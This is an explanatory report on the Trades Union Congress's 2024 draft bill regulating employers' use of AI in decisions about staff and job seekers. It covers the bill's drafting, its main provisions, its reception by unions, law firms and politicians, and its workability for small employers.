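# Reception of the Trades Union Congress draft AI employment bill

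## What did the TUC bill propose, and who drew it up?

The Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill is a draft law on how employers in Great Britain may use AI to make decisions about staff and job seekers. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, published it on 18 April 2024. It is laid out like a parliamentary bill, with 52 sections, four schedules and long explanatory notes, but nobody ever introduced it in Parliament. Some TUC documents call the same text the Artificial Intelligence (Employment and Regulation) Bill.

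### Gaps in the law and an earlier bill

The TUC has 47 member unions with nearly five and a half million members between them, according to its *Congress 2026 General Council Report* (2026). When it published the bill, it had already spent four years working on what it calls algorithmic management, in which software does parts of a manager's job such as sifting applicants, allocating shifts, scoring performance and recommending discipline. *The AI Bill project*, a TUC background paper to the bill, accepts that equality, data protection, and health and safety law already gave workers some protection. It also lists the gaps in that protection that the barristers Robin Allen KC and Dee Masters identified in a 2021 legal report for the TUC. Workers often could not find out how a system had reached a decision. The law gave them too little protection against discriminatory algorithms, employers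 held nearly all the data, and staff had little say before employers introduced a system.

The government at the time did not plan to fill these gaps with legislation. Its white paper of March 2023 offered principles without statutory force, which the TUC thought would leave the UK an "international outlier". Polling also supported the TUC's case. In a YouGov survey of 1,451 working adults in April 2024, 69% thought employers should have to consult staff before introducing technologies such as AI, and 86% opposed using AI to decide whom to fire. But these answers concern general principles, so they are weak evidence of support for the bill's detailed rules.

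The Labour MP Mick Whitley had introduced an earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Workers' Rights) Bill, on 17 May 2023. He used the ten-minute rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. Such bills rarely pass, as Computer Weekly noted in *Worker-focused AI Bill introduced by backbench MP Mick Whitley* (2023). Whitley drew on a 2021 TUC manifesto. In his speech, published in Hansard, the official record of debates, as *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Workers’ Rights)* (2023), he proposed a duty to consult staff and unions before introducing AI, human review of high-risk decisions, a reversed burden of proof in discrimination claims about AI, and a right to disconnect. The TUC bill includes all four proposals.

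Whitley had no printed text to show MPs that day, and he admitted he was "realistic about its chances of becoming law". The Commons set the second reading for 24 November. But the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in October, as Computer Weekly reported in *TUC publishes legislative proposal to protect workers from AI*.

### The drafting

The TUC launched its own taskforce in September 2023, while Whitley's bill was still waiting for its second reading. Allen and Masters, who run the AI Law Consultancy at Cloisters, a barristers' chambers, wrote the TUC bill. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a research group at the University of Cambridge, provided the secretariat. Its executive director, Gina Neff, and the TUC's assistant general secretary, Kate Bell, co-chaired a special advisory committee. Accounts of the centre's role differ slightly. The centre's *Draft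 law calls for protections at work when employers use AI* (2024) describes the bill as "co-produced", whereas the TUC credits the centre with helping to administer the project.

The committee included techUK, the technology industry's trade association, and the Chartered Institute of Personnel and Development (CIPD), the professional body for personnel managers. Several unions had seats, including GMB, USDAW and Prospect, as did the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the British Computer Society and academics from Oxford and Cambridge. At the launch the TUC also named four MPs: the Conservative David Davis, Darren Jones and Whitley from Labour, and Chris Stephens of the Scottish National Party (parties as given in Computer Weekly's *TUC launches AI taskforce for workers’ rights and societal benefit*).

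The committee met three times between September 2023 and February 2024. Members received the latest draft before each meeting and could comment in writing or in person, and the barristers then revised the text. They finished on 20 February, and the TUC's executive committee approved publication on 5 March.

The TUC says that the policy in the bill is its own, and that readers should not attribute it to the other organisations on the committee unless those organisations say so. Ben Willmott, the CIPD's head of policy, said in HR Magazine's *TUC launches AI taskforce to safeguard workers' rights* that the institute wanted to inform any future legislation, a similarly limited aim. A seat on the committee is therefore evidence that an organisation had the chance to comment on drafts, but not that employers' or industry bodies agreed with the result.

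### High-risk decision-making

Most of the duties apply when an employer uses AI for "high-risk decision-making". Allen and Masters (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*, define decision-making as any decision by an employer or its agent about a worker, employee or jobseeker that an AI system takes or supports, so an employer cannot avoid these duties by having a manager approve the system's recommendation. Under section 6, decision-making is high-risk if it could produce legal effects for the person or "other similarly significant effects", a test close to one in the UK's general data protection law.

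Schedule 2 lists activities that count as high-risk unless the employer proves otherwise. They include recruitment, pay, working hours, performance assessment, discipline, dismissal, references, and tracking people's location or movements.

The explanatory notes give examples of what is and is not covered. A supermarket system that sets shifts from footfall and weather is covered, even though it uses no personal data about staff. Filtering data in a spreadsheet is not, and neither is a bottle factory's use of AI to plan output, provided that shift times stay the same. The scope is still wide, because a potential effect on rights under the Equality Act 2010 is enough, and the drafters treat any tool with a potential for discrimination as high-risk.

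The bill's rights also differ in whom they protect. In British law, employees have a contract of employment, while "workers" is a larger group that includes employees and people who personally do work for a business without being its employees or running a business of their own. Most of the AI rights cover all workers and also jobseekers, a new category that includes people who have not applied for a particular post. The dismissal rules cover only employees.

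### Duties before and during use

An employer would first have to complete a Workplace AI Risk Assessment, or WAIRA (section 14). It would describe the system, the steps others took to build it, the data it uses and the logic behind its decisions. The employer would also have to assess the risks to workers' rights under health and safety, human rights, equality and data protection law, and set out measures to remove them. Further assessments, required at least every 12 months, would also have to cover inaccurate decisions, effects on groups protected by equality law, harmful incidents, and how often a human reviewer changed the outcome. In one of the drafters' examples, a warehouse uses AI to flag unsafe behaviour. After a year, a manager checks 10% of the alerts against CCTV footage, records the false positives and looks at whether they affect some groups more than others.

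Section 15 requires the employer to consult affected staff by sharing the WAIRA with them, listening to their concerns and discussing how to remove or change the system's adverse aspects. The employer must do this at least a month before high-risk decision-making starts and every 12 months after that.

Section 39 adds collective consultation, an employer's legal duty to consult a recognised union or, where there is none, employee representatives. Employers already have this duty when they propose 20 or more redundancies at one establishment within 90 days, according to *When you must consult*, by Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes. The TUC bill copies this model without the threshold of 20, so a system that affected a single employee could trigger the duty. The employer would have to consult "with a view to reaching agreement", but the union would have no veto.

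Employers would also keep a register of the AI systems they use for high-risk decisions, open to workers, employees and jobseekers (section 16). They would have three months from a system's first use to add it to the register.

### Rights for individuals

Anyone whom a high-risk decision harms, or might reasonably be expected to harm, could ask for a plain written explanation of how the decision affects them personally (section 17). They could also ask for a human with suitable training to reconsider the decision, with the power to change it (section 18). The employer would normally have 28 days to respond to either request.

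Neither right applies where compliance is not reasonably practicable. The drafters give the example of a man who never saw an advertisement for a nursing job because an AI tool chose which of a platform's more than a million users would see it. They think the employer would not have to work out why the tool excluded him. The right to an explanation is therefore weakest where the system is largest and hardest to inspect, and where an applicant is least likely to learn anything without help.

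Section 21 of the bill would prohibit emotion recognition only in high-risk decision-making that harms a worker, employee or jobseeker, or might reasonably be expected to. The term covers AI that infers attention, emotions or intentions from biometric data such as facial images. Software that checks whether staff are paying attention to online training meets the definition, but an employer could still use it if no such decision followed. The Minderoo Centre therefore overstated the prohibition when it wrote that the bill would ban emotion recognition at work "outright".

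### Discrimination and the audit defence

Under the Equality Act, an employer has to disprove discrimination only after the claimant has established facts from which a tribunal could conclude that it took place. It is hard for a claimant to establish such facts when nobody outside the supplier understands the software. Section 29 of the TUC bill would remove this requirement. Once a claimant alleged discrimination resulting from reliance on an AI system, the employer would lose unless it proved that neither the system nor its own people had discriminated.

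An employer that could not prove this would still have the audit defence. It would need to show three things:

- it did not create or modify the system;
- it audited the system for discrimination, at each stage of its development, before using it for high-risk decisions;
- it had safeguards in place after the audit, including monitored steps to stop staff from using the system in a discriminatory way.

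The defence fails if the employer puts the system to a use that it did not envisage when it acquired it.

Two of the drafters' examples illustrate this. In the first, a company buys a tool that assigns people to project teams, audits it, and reviews its effects on different groups every year. A woman complains that the tool keeps assigning her to inferior projects because of her sex. The company wins even though it cannot explain the assignments. In the second, a manager dismisses someone after weighing an AI recommendation alongside four other factors. The employer had audited the tool and told managers to record their reasons, but nobody checked those reasons, so the defence fails. The manager is not personally liable, because section 27 protects employees who relied "to any extent" on AI that their employer had deployed.

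This concession to employers could leave a claimant with an unexplained and possibly discriminatory result and no remedy against the employer, although the bill does not rule out claims against others in the supply chain.

### Dismissal, disconnection and union data

Section 33 would make a dismissal automatically unfair if the main reason for it was unfair reliance on high-risk decision-making. The employer would have to show that its reliance was fair, and the tribunal would consider whether the employer had complied with the duties above. Employees would be protected from their first day of employment, whereas most then needed two years' service to claim unfair dismissal.

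The right to disconnect, in section 31, would stop employers from requiring employees to answer work messages or do other work outside their normal hours, except in a genuine emergency or under a collective or workforce agreement. It would apply whether or not the employer uses AI, although the TUC presents it as a guard against AI-driven work intensification. Allen and Masters adapted the wording from a proposal by the think tank Autonomy.

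Section 38 would give unions a right to the data about their members that an employer uses, or proposes to use, for AI decision-making, whether high-risk or not. The employer would have two months to supply the data, which would be anonymised unless the members agreed otherwise in writing. Any member could opt out. The section does not limit this right to unions that the employer recognises, so a union with only a few members at a firm could make a request.

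### Enforcement and help for employers

Individuals would enforce most of these rights in employment tribunals, where, as Allen and Masters note, each side usually pays its own costs whatever the result. The employer would have to prove that it had complied with the duties on assessment, consultation, registers, explanation and reconsideration. A tribunal could award compensation, including for injury to feelings, and recommend changes such as retraining staff or withdrawing a system that the employer cannot explain. An employer that ignored a recommendation could face a further award. The bill would not create a new AI regulator, but existing regulators could demand to see WAIRAs and registers.

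Some provisions are meant to help employers and developers. The Act would take full effect two years after it passed, though ministers could bring parts of it into force at other times. Section 45 allows regulatory sandboxes. In these controlled trials, developers can test a new system under the Information Commissioner's supervision while agreed parts of the Act do not apply.

Section 46 would let the government exempt microbusinesses, meaning employers with fewer than 10 employees, or lighten their duties. Microbusinesses would get no relief until a minister used this power. The power covers only the WAIRA, direct consultation, the register, explanations, reconsideration and union data, so the smallest employers would still face the new burden of proof, the right to disconnect and the duty of collective consultation.

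### A draft without parliamentary standing

The TUC's text was detailed but had no legal status. A parliamentary bill is a proposed law that someone has introduced into Parliament. It becomes an Act only after both Houses approve it and it receives Royal Assent, as the UK government explains in its guide *Legislative process*. Ministers sometimes publish their own bills in draft, and a parliamentary committee may then take evidence on them. An outside body is not entitled to have its draft examined in this way.

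The draft looks unfinished. It is headed "As introduced", but the line for the sponsoring MP reads "Presented by xxx", and several of the caps on compensation are given as "£xx". The missing caps matter because the size of an award strongly affects how seriously employers take a duty. An employer that fails to consult properly on collective redundancies can now owe up to 180 days' pay for each affected employee, double the limit before April 2026, according to the government's page *Collective Redundancy*. The TUC bill gives no figure for failing to consult on AI. Its enforcement clause for collective consultation also contains a drafting error. The new duty is in section 198C of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, but the clause lets people complain only about breaches of sections 198A and 198B, which the 1992 Act already contains.

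A parliamentary drafter could repair all of this quickly, but finding a sponsor was harder. For any of the text to become law, an MP or peer would have to introduce the bill, a minister would have to take up its ideas, or a member would have to propose parts of it as amendments to another bill on a closely related subject.

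## Who welcomed the bill in 2024, and who doubted it?

Most of the people who praised the TUC bill in April 2024 had helped make it. Commercial law firms, which had no part in making it, took it seriously but mostly doubted that Parliament would pass it soon or unchanged. The Conservative government replied without discussing the bill's contents, and the main employers' bodies appear to have said nothing about it in public.

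### Statements at the launch

The TUC's press release, *UK is “losing race against time” to regulate AI in the workplace* (2024), includes statements from six people outside the TUC, all connected with the bill. Allen and Masters drafted it, and Neff co-chaired the advisory committee. The other three came from organisations with seats on that committee: Adam Leon Smith of the British Computer Society, Anna Thomas of the Institute for the Future of Work, and Adam Cantwell-Corn of the campaign group Connected by Data.

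Supporters liked different things about the bill. Allen and Masters said that many commentators had called for controls on AI at work, but nobody had drafted them before. Thomas thought the bill would keep the UK in line with other countries' rules, and that collective access to data and repeated impact assessments would help innovation. Smith called it a "balanced framework" that would guide employers as well as protect staff. Cantwell-Corn valued it for turning principles into "actionable rights and responsibilities". His organisation, Connected by Data, calls the TUC's approach "best-in-class" on its web page *AI and Employment Bill*, where it also says it was a special advisor on the project.

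These six knew the text better than most later commentators, but they or their organisations had worked on the project they were judging. Smith spoke as an individual fellow of the British Computer Society, and he did not say in his statement that the society had endorsed the bill.

### Unions and the Scottish AI Alliance

The union Prospect also had a seat on the committee, as it says in *TUC launches draft AI Bill to ensure worker voice on AI* (2024). Prospect's general secretary, Mike Clancy, told the launch event that existing law was inadequate, above all as a check on managers who make decisions unilaterally. He also said that unions needed a new generation of representatives who could discuss technology confidently with employers. The bill's success depends on this in practice, because a right to be consulted about a WAIRA is of little use to a representative who cannot understand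 it.

Two other union bodies wrote about the bill, and neither mentioned helping to draft it. Aegis, a union with members at the insurer Aegon, called it a thorough resource for any government and said the next task was to build the political will to use it. *TUC creates draft bill to ensure worker protections* (2024), from Nautilus Federation, a group of maritime unions, says the bill sets out a "clear plan". The rest of the item summarises the bill and quotes no union official in support.

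Neither body is on the list of committee members. But the TUC also sent the drafts to a working group of 21 affiliated unions, which could comment in writing. Its background paper does not name the 21, so a union that was not on the committee may still have seen the drafts.

The Scottish AI Alliance, which promotes Scotland's national AI strategy, gave the warmest response from outside the listed organisations. In *The Evolution of Worker’s Rights in the Age of AI*, McDonald (2024), who leads the alliance's public engagement work, called the bill "progressive" and the reversed burden of proof a huge step forward. McDonald also compared the employers' register with the Scottish AI Register, which had recently become mandatory for the public sector. The article is a friendly introduction to the bill and does not consider objections. Like the Minderoo Centre, it overstates the ban on emotion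 recognition.

### What the poll can show

The TUC published the bill together with its YouGov poll. YouGov questioned 2,324 UK adults online on 4 and 5 April 2024, two weeks before the launch, and weighted the results to represent the adult population. According to the TUC, YouGov asked only the 1,451 in full-time or part-time work about AI. Some press coverage left out this detail. *British unions want new law to stop firms from using AI* (Hogg, 2024), for example, gave the sample as more than 2,300 adults.

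Majorities supported consultation and opposed AI in dismissals. In addition, 77% opposed using AI to make hiring decisions, and 71% opposed using it in decisions on performance management and bonuses. McDonald also reports that 88% agreed a human should have the final say when employers use AI in hiring, 83% when they use it for performance and bonuses, and 90% when they use it in firing.

The TUC's paper summarises the answers but does not print the questions, and their wording could matter a good deal. A respondent who opposes AI "being used to make hiring decisions" may be thinking of software that rejects people on its own or of a tool that ranks applications for a recruiter to read, both of which the TUC bill would regulate.

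The respondents had also not seen the bill, which was still unpublished. None of the reported results concerns the audit defence, the burden of proof, union access to data or the right to disconnect. The result on consultation comes closest to a provision of the bill, the duty in section 15. On hiring, most respondents were stricter than the TUC, whose bill would let employers keep using AI once they had assessed the risks and consulted staff. The answers on the final say were also stricter than the bill, because section 18 offers human reconsideration only to people who ask for it. Someone who wanted to ban AI from personnel decisions could have given the same answers as someone who would have supported the bill. The poll is still good evidence that most workers distrusted these uses of AI and wanted a say in them.

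McDonald also compares the four UK nations. Support for AI in hiring decisions was 6% among respondents in Scotland, 10% in Wales, 15% in England and 18% in Northern Ireland. These comparisons are much less certain than the UK totals. If the sample matched the population, about 120 respondents lived in Scotland and about 40 in Northern Ireland, so the 18% would represent about seven people.

### What employment lawyers expected

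Several commercial law firms wrote for employers about the bill before the general election of 4 July 2024. None of the six firms discussed here is on the TUC's list of committee members. The TUC was optimistic in its launch blog post, writing that the bill could "swiftly make it onto the statute books" if parliamentarians supported it.

The lawyers' forecasts depended mainly on who would win the election. Greenwoods' *Ten key proposals* called progress unlikely before the election, because the TUC and the Conservative government "aren't best of friends", but said a Labour victory might change this. Bird & Bird's *Employment Legal Update featured in the Global Gambling Monthly Roundup* warned that the proposals might never become law, but said Labour might be more receptive. On 21 May Linklaters wrote that the bill "could prove influential" and might form the basis of future legislation.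 It also mentioned a possible change of government. Taylor Wessing said it was unclear whether the bill would get through Parliament in any form.

In *Is the UK's "pro-innovation" approach to AI regulation sustainable?* (2024), published on the day of the launch, CMS raised the possibility of a "watered-down" version of the bill that balanced the interests of employers and employees, but did not predict that one would pass. Reed Smith made the firmest forecast. It thought the bill was unlikely to become law as drafted, even if the next government decided to legislate, though it could serve as a framework for discussion.

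Linklaters and Reed Smith disagreed less than it seems, since a draft can influence later law without passing. Some of the firms also overstated the bill's status. Reed Smith, for instance, wrote that it "competes with" the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill from the Conservative peer Lord Holmes, but only Holmes's bill had been introduced in the House of Lords.

### What they thought of its contents

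The same notes contain fewer judgements of the bill's merits. Linklaters was the most favourable, calling the bill a "helpful blueprint". It thought the bill avoided being too prescriptive because it dealt only with high-risk and prohibited uses of AI. This is generous, since Schedule 2 presumes many ordinary management decisions to be high-risk. CMS described the definition as broad and briefly mentioned the administrative burden. Linklaters also pointed out that the penalties for misusing emotion recognition were much lighter than the European Union's. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while the TUC bill offers the worker compensation from a tribunal.

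Taylor Wessing observed that the bill went beyond protecting employees by giving unions new rights over AI systems and staff data. The firm did not say whether it considered this a fault. Bird & Bird, in a newsletter for gambling companies, called the subject "interesting and somewhat divisive". It did not say who disagreed or about what, so the phrase is poor evidence of opposition.

CMS also disputed the TUC's "international outlier" argument, which cited new AI laws in the United States, the EU, China and Canada. CMS considered the EU the outlier among major economies, because it alone had passed such a law and the American approach resembled the British one. They disagreed partly because the TUC also counted measures that governments were still developing.

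The right to disconnect drew the most consistent criticism. Taylor Wessing thought the TUC had included it "somewhat tangentially", and Reed Smith noted that it was not specific to AI. CMS at first found its inclusion "slightly incongruous" but then partly defended it, accepting that hybrid working and technology that monitored workers' hours and productivity were weakening the boundary between work and private life. An earlier TUC report had recorded workers' concerns about such technology.

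Yet CMS and Bird & Bird also saw this right as one of the bill's closest links to Labour's plans. Labour had proposed a "right to switch off", which CMS thought might help this part of the bill progress after the election. Reed Smith was more cautious because Labour's version, which would let employers and workers agree their own policies or contract terms, did not go as far as section 31.

### Labour and the Conservative government

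Justin Madders, Labour's shadow employment minister, was the most prominent politician to take up the bill. On the day of the launch, the Morning Star reported that he would contribute to that evening's event. Prospect later quoted him as saying that algorithmic decision-making had crept into many workplaces and reduced managers' discretion, with effects on health. He also questioned whether people had adequate protection. He was sympathetic in these remarks but did not promise that Labour would adopt the bill.

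Madders had already mentioned the bill in the House of Commons debate *AI: Regulation* (2024) on 17 April, when he told MPs that the TUC would launch it the next day and asked how the government would stop AI from weakening workers' rights. Michelle Donelan, the Conservative technology secretary, replied that AI could relieve teachers and medical staff of administrative work, that technology had always changed the labour market, and that the government was reforming skills training. She did not mention the bill or workers' rights.

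Donelan's better-known line from that day, "we will not rush to legislate", came a few moments earlier, in reply to a question from the Labour MP Chris Elmore about safeguards for the most advanced AI models. It was not about the TUC bill either. She then told another Labour MP, Nia Griffith, that the government would legislate eventually but wanted to get the law right. The government had already taken this position in February, when, according to Taylor Wessing, it said that every country would need AI legislation "once understanding of risk has matured".

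The nearest thing to a direct government reply is a statement from Donelan's department in The Independent's *TUC calls for AI to be regulated in the workplace*. A spokesperson said that AI should not come at the expense of employment rights. The statement also cited £290 million invested since 2018 in skills for jobs in and with AI, and a £10 million package to support regulators, but did not address any of the bill's provisions. Guernsey Press' *TUC calls for AI to be regulated in the workplace* (2024) carried part of the same statement on 17 April, so the department, like Donelan, had responded before the TUC published the text. Neither response shows that ministers had studied and rejected the bill, although their general policy made their support unlikely.

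Lord Holmes, a Conservative, was not content with that policy. He had told Computer Weekly in March that a "wait and see" approach was not good enough when AI was already harming people in recruitment. But he was speaking about AI regulation in general, a month before the TUC bill appeared, so he was not endorsing the bill.

### Employers' bodies

The Confederation of British Industry (CBI), the Federation of Small Businesses, the Institute of Directors, techUK and the CIPD do not appear to have published statements on the bill itself. Three years earlier, in the CBI's *Our response to the TUC's AI at work report* (2021), its director of innovation, Felicity Burch, agreed that the "right legal framework" was crucial and urged businesses to engage closely with their employees. She did not say whether the right framework required new legislation. Griffith told the Commons on 17 April 2024 that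 the Federation of Small Businesses considered a regulatory framework urgent, but he was reporting its view on AI regulation generally.

The silence of techUK and the CIPD is harder to interpret, because both had seats on the advisory committee. They may have had no serious objection to the bill, may not have wanted to criticise a project they had advised, or may have seen little point in commenting on a text that the government was not going to introduce. No public statement explains their silence. Neither The Independent nor Hogg quoted an employers' body on the bill, so the closest thing to an employers' view from these months is the commentary of the law firms that advise employers.

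## Would the bill have been workable for employers?

A large company with its own personnel and legal departments could probably have complied with the TUC bill. A small firm buying ready-made software would have found it much harder, mainly because of the audit defence and because the drafters left many practical questions to later guidance.

### A 40-person firm buys ranking software

Suppose a firm with 40 employees wants to use AI software to rank job applicants from 1 September. A manager will read the ranking and decide whom to interview. Schedule 2 lists recruitment, so a tribunal would presume the ranking to be high-risk despite the manager's role. The firm is too large for the microbusiness power to apply.

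The firm starts with the WAIRA, for which Allen and Masters list 12 required items. Some are easy to supply, such as the purpose of the software and the start date. Section 14 also requires the logic of the system and a description of its "value chain", meaning the steps that went into building it, and the firm depends on its supplier for these. The firm may leave out an item if including it is not reasonably practicable. If the supplier refuses to explain how it trained the model, the firm can probably record the refusal and carry on, but it cannot skip the WAIRA itself.

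The firm then has to consult staff by 1 August, a month before it first uses the software. Section 15 has no "reasonably practicable" exception, and it is unclear whom the firm must consult. The duty covers workers and employees who may be affected, which would include staff who apply for promotion through the software but not outside applicants, even though the software ranks them. If the software ranks only outsiders, perhaps no staff are affected, but the section also requires employers to share the WAIRA with "their employees and workers", so a cautious firm would send it to all 40 staff.

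Collective consultation under section 39 raises the same question. If the ranking may affect employees and the firm has no recognised union or suitable existing representatives, the firm would have to organise an election for representatives, by secret ballot as far as reasonably practicable.

Suppose 150 people apply, and on 1 October one of them learns that the software ranked her too low for an interview. The firm has until 1 December to enter the software in its register, so she may find no entry there. She has three months to ask for a written explanation and six months to ask for human reconsideration, and the firm normally has 28 days to answer each request. If the firm has not nominated a trained reviewer, its most senior person must do the review. If she waits until March to ask for reconsideration, the firm will probably have filled the post, and the bill does not say what a reviewer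 should do then.

The other rejected applicants could make the same requests. The firm can refuse a request that is vexatious or excessive, but the factors listed in the bill concern one person's repeated requests, so a large number of requests from different applicants might not qualify. The firm also need not explain a decision that a person has already reconsidered. This exception is more useful, because a manager could reread a rejected application instead of working out why the software ranked it low.

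The firm must repeat both the WAIRA and the consultation at least every 12 months. The new WAIRA has to assess how the ranking affected groups protected by equality law. With 150 applicants, some of those groups may contain only a handful of people, too few to tell bias from chance.

### The applicant's discrimination claim

If the rejected applicant claims the software marked her down because she is a woman, section 29 requires the firm to prove that neither the software nor the manager discriminated. Allen and Masters accept in their notes that an employer may be unable to prove this with an opaque system, which is why they included the audit defence.

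The firm did not create the software but may have modified it. Suppliers often let customers choose how much weight to give experience or qualifications. The bill does not define "modify", and it lists "application configuration" among the stages of building a system. If a tribunal decided that choosing the weights was a modification, the firm would lose the defence even though it had used the product as the supplier intended.

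The audit is a bigger problem. CMS suggested that employers worried about the burden of proof might find "some relief" in the defence, which it summarised as requiring a thorough audit plus safeguards. The bill is more demanding than that, because the employer must have audited the system for discrimination at each stage of the value chain. Section 4 names ten stages, from acquiring training data to configuring the application. A 40-person firm cannot inspect most of them, so it would rely on the supplier's documents and on certificates from outside bodies. A tribunal would have to consider official guidance, technical standards and any certification by an approved body, but none of these would guarantee that the defence succeeded.

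The safeguards are more manageable. In one of the drafters' examples, a company uses AI to recommend pay, and a woman receives less than a man. The company cannot explain the difference but still wins, because it audited the tool, the manager checked that the recommendation was reasonable and had training in automation bias (the tendency to trust a computer too readily), and the company's monitoring found no general pattern of lower pay for women. A small firm could copy most of this, but the initial audit would be difficult.

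### The objections about burden and scope

CMS concluded that the duties on assessment, records, consultation, explanation and reconsideration "may" create a substantial administrative burden, but did not estimate any costs. The drafters' explanatory notes contain no estimate either, so the bill's own documents do not show how many hours the 40-person firm would need to comply.

The Conservative peer Lord Sharpe of Epsom made the fullest case against such duties in June 2025. He was discussing amendments to the government's Employment Rights Bill, not the TUC bill. The amendments, from the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones, would have required a workplace AI risk and impact assessment (WAIRIA) and a month's consultation before deployment. These duties are similar enough to the TUC's that his objections are worth testing against its text.

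Sharpe thought the amendments' definition of AI was so broad that it could include predictive text, email sorting, payroll systems and basic data analytics, according to the debate record on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings. The TUC bill's definition is also very broad. It takes the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and adds a list of functions that includes translation and generating text. But most of the bill's duties depend on high-risk decision-making, so predictive text and email sorting would rarely trigger them. The notes also exclude processes that are simply automated, routine and low impact, which would probably cover payroll software that only multiplies hours by an agreed rate.

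Sharpe named rota planning as a low-risk use that Parliament should not burden, but Schedule 2 presumes that any system setting working hours is high-risk. The TUC's position is understandable, because a changed shift can disrupt childcare or reduce someone's pay. Tighter drafting would not settle this disagreement, which is about which management decisions matter.

An employer could try to rebut the presumption, and ministers could make regulations on how to do so. Allen and Masters suggest the regulations might cover routine decisions with significant human control, or a process agreed with a recognised union. An agreed process would help employers that already bargain with unions more than it would help most small firms.

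### Small firms and changing software

Sharpe said that a WAIRIA might be possible for large employers but would be burdensome for small and medium-sized ones and, in many cases, "entirely unworkable". The TUC bill only partly addresses this, because its microbusiness power does not cover small employers (usually defined in government surveys as those with 10 to 49 staff) or medium-sized ones (50 to 249). Ministers could still lighten these employers' duties, because section 14 allows guidance on WAIRAs to vary with the size of the employer. Until ministers issued such guidance, a firm with 40 staff would face the same 12-item list as a supermarket chain.

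He also argued that because employers develop AI systems in stages, formal consultation "at every turn" could paralyse progress. This objection is weaker against the TUC bill. Sharpe described the WAIRIA as something employers would repeat at least annually or whenever the system changed. The TUC bill sets only a 12-month interval for repeating the assessment and leaves guidance to cover changes to the system. Employers would have to record changes in their register within three months, but it is unclear whether they would have to consult again after each software update. However, staff could be reading a WAIRA almost a year old about a system that had since changed substantially.

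Frequent updates would do more to weaken the audit defence. The employer must audit a system before using it for high-risk decisions, and the drafters count retraining as a stage of the value chain. The bill does not specify whether the original audit still protects an employer whose supplier retrains its ranking model every month. To be sure of the defence, the employer might have to ask for new evidence after every update.

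### Overlap with data protection law

Sharpe's last objection was that several of the proposals before the Lords risked duplicating the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, and existing employment safeguards. *Make Work Pay* (2026), a UK government consultation paper on workplace monitoring technologies, explains that employers must already complete a data protection impact assessment where data processing is intrusive or high-risk, for example because it involves profiling. The assessment describes the processing and its purpose, considers whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and identifies the risks and ways to reduce them.

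A firm that had done this for its ranking software would already have much of the material for a WAIRA. It would still have to add the value chain, accuracy monitoring, and risks under equality, human rights, and health and safety law. It would also have to share the result with staff and repeat the assessment every year. The more the two assessments overlap, the less extra work the WAIRA involves, so the objections about duplication and burden partly weaken each other. A single combined form would have answered both, but the bill does not provide for one.

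The overlap is smaller for explanations and human review. When the TUC published its bill, Article 22 of the UK GDPR generally prohibited significant decisions made solely by automated means, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which allow most such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, but keep stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. According to the UK government, Article 22C requires organisations to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, ask for human intervention and challenge the outcome.

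These safeguards resemble sections 17 and 18 of the TUC bill, but they apply only where no human is meaningfully involved. In the 40-person firm, a manager reads the ranking. If he weighs the applications himself, the TUC bill would apply but Article 22C would not. If he just interviews the top five, the decision may count as solely automated, in which case both sets of rules would apply. The 2025 Act gave employers more freedom to automate decisions.

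The bill's duty to consult overlaps least with existing law. The UK government says employers must currently consult staff only in limited circumstances, such as on health and safety matters or after staff make a valid request for a consultation agreement, and that these rules do not generally cover the routine adoption of workplace technology. Sharpe's point is fair for risk assessments, but it does not rebut the TUC's case for a duty to consult.

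### Evidence from the 2026 consultation

Between July and September 2026, the UK government asked employers directly about burden, in a paper on monitoring tools with or without AI. The paper was not about the TUC bill, but one of its options was a duty to consult and negotiate with unions or staff representatives. The answers would be useful evidence on sections 15 and 39 of the bill, but less useful on recruitment, because the paper defines the technology by its use of information about workers.

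Few of those answers are public. The CBI (2026) invited its members in July to shape its response, but neither it nor the other main employers' bodies appear to have published one. The nearest statement from an industry body, by techUK (2025), is older and concerns the Employment Rights Bill, not AI. techUK said that small and medium-sized firms lacked the resources for the "extra burden" of union involvement under a proposed right of access to workplaces. It considered collective consultation broadly positive, but said that large employers with many sites found meaningful consultation on redundancies difficult. This suggests that being large would not by itself make section 39 easy for an employer to follow.

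Law firms that advise employers were readier to comment on the 2026 proposals. Birketts thought a statutory duty to consult would be a substantial change for many employers, and A&O Shearman called the option "more operationally burdensome" than the alternatives. In Pinsent Masons' *‘Consult first’ duty considered for use of employee monitoring tech*, the data protection lawyer Stephanie Lees said the duty would add another layer of oversight. She warned that consulting works councils, the elected staff bodies common in the European Union, can take a long time because employers face extensive questions. But she said most employers introducing monitoring technology would already be doing a data protection impact assessment. If she is right, the assessment in the TUC bill would be a smaller change for them than the consultation.

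The UK government listed similar drawbacks in a paper. It said that smaller businesses may lack the personnel staff or expertise to consult effectively, that the rules for redundancies suit one-off events better than software introduced through pilots and updates, and that a definition could easily be too broad or too narrow. The point about redundancies is relevant to the TUC bill because section 39 copies that model. These are officials' expectations, and the paper does not measure any of the costs.

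### The case for clear rules

Supporters reply that employers also lose out when technology is used poorly. The TUC's *Make Work Pay*, its response to the consultation, argues that introducing monitoring without consultation undermines trust and wastes workers' knowledge of the job, so the technology works less well. Adam Cantwell-Corn, who had praised the bill at its launch and now leads the TUC's policy on AI, co-wrote the response. It cites a 2020 survey of 7,500 Prospect members in which more than 70% had no confidence in how their employers involved them in decisions on technology. The survey is good evidence of distrust among one union's members, but it cannot show that a legal duty to consult would remedy it.

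The Communication Workers Union, which had a seat on the bill's advisory committee, made a similar argument. Its submission links monitoring to stress, sickness absence and lower staff retention, all of which cost employers money, according to CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU response to government consultation on workplace monitoring technologies* (2026). Baroness O'Grady, a former head of the TUC, had argued in the same Lords debate as Sharpe that AI could raise productivity if employers shared the gains fairly and agreed with workers on how to introduce it.

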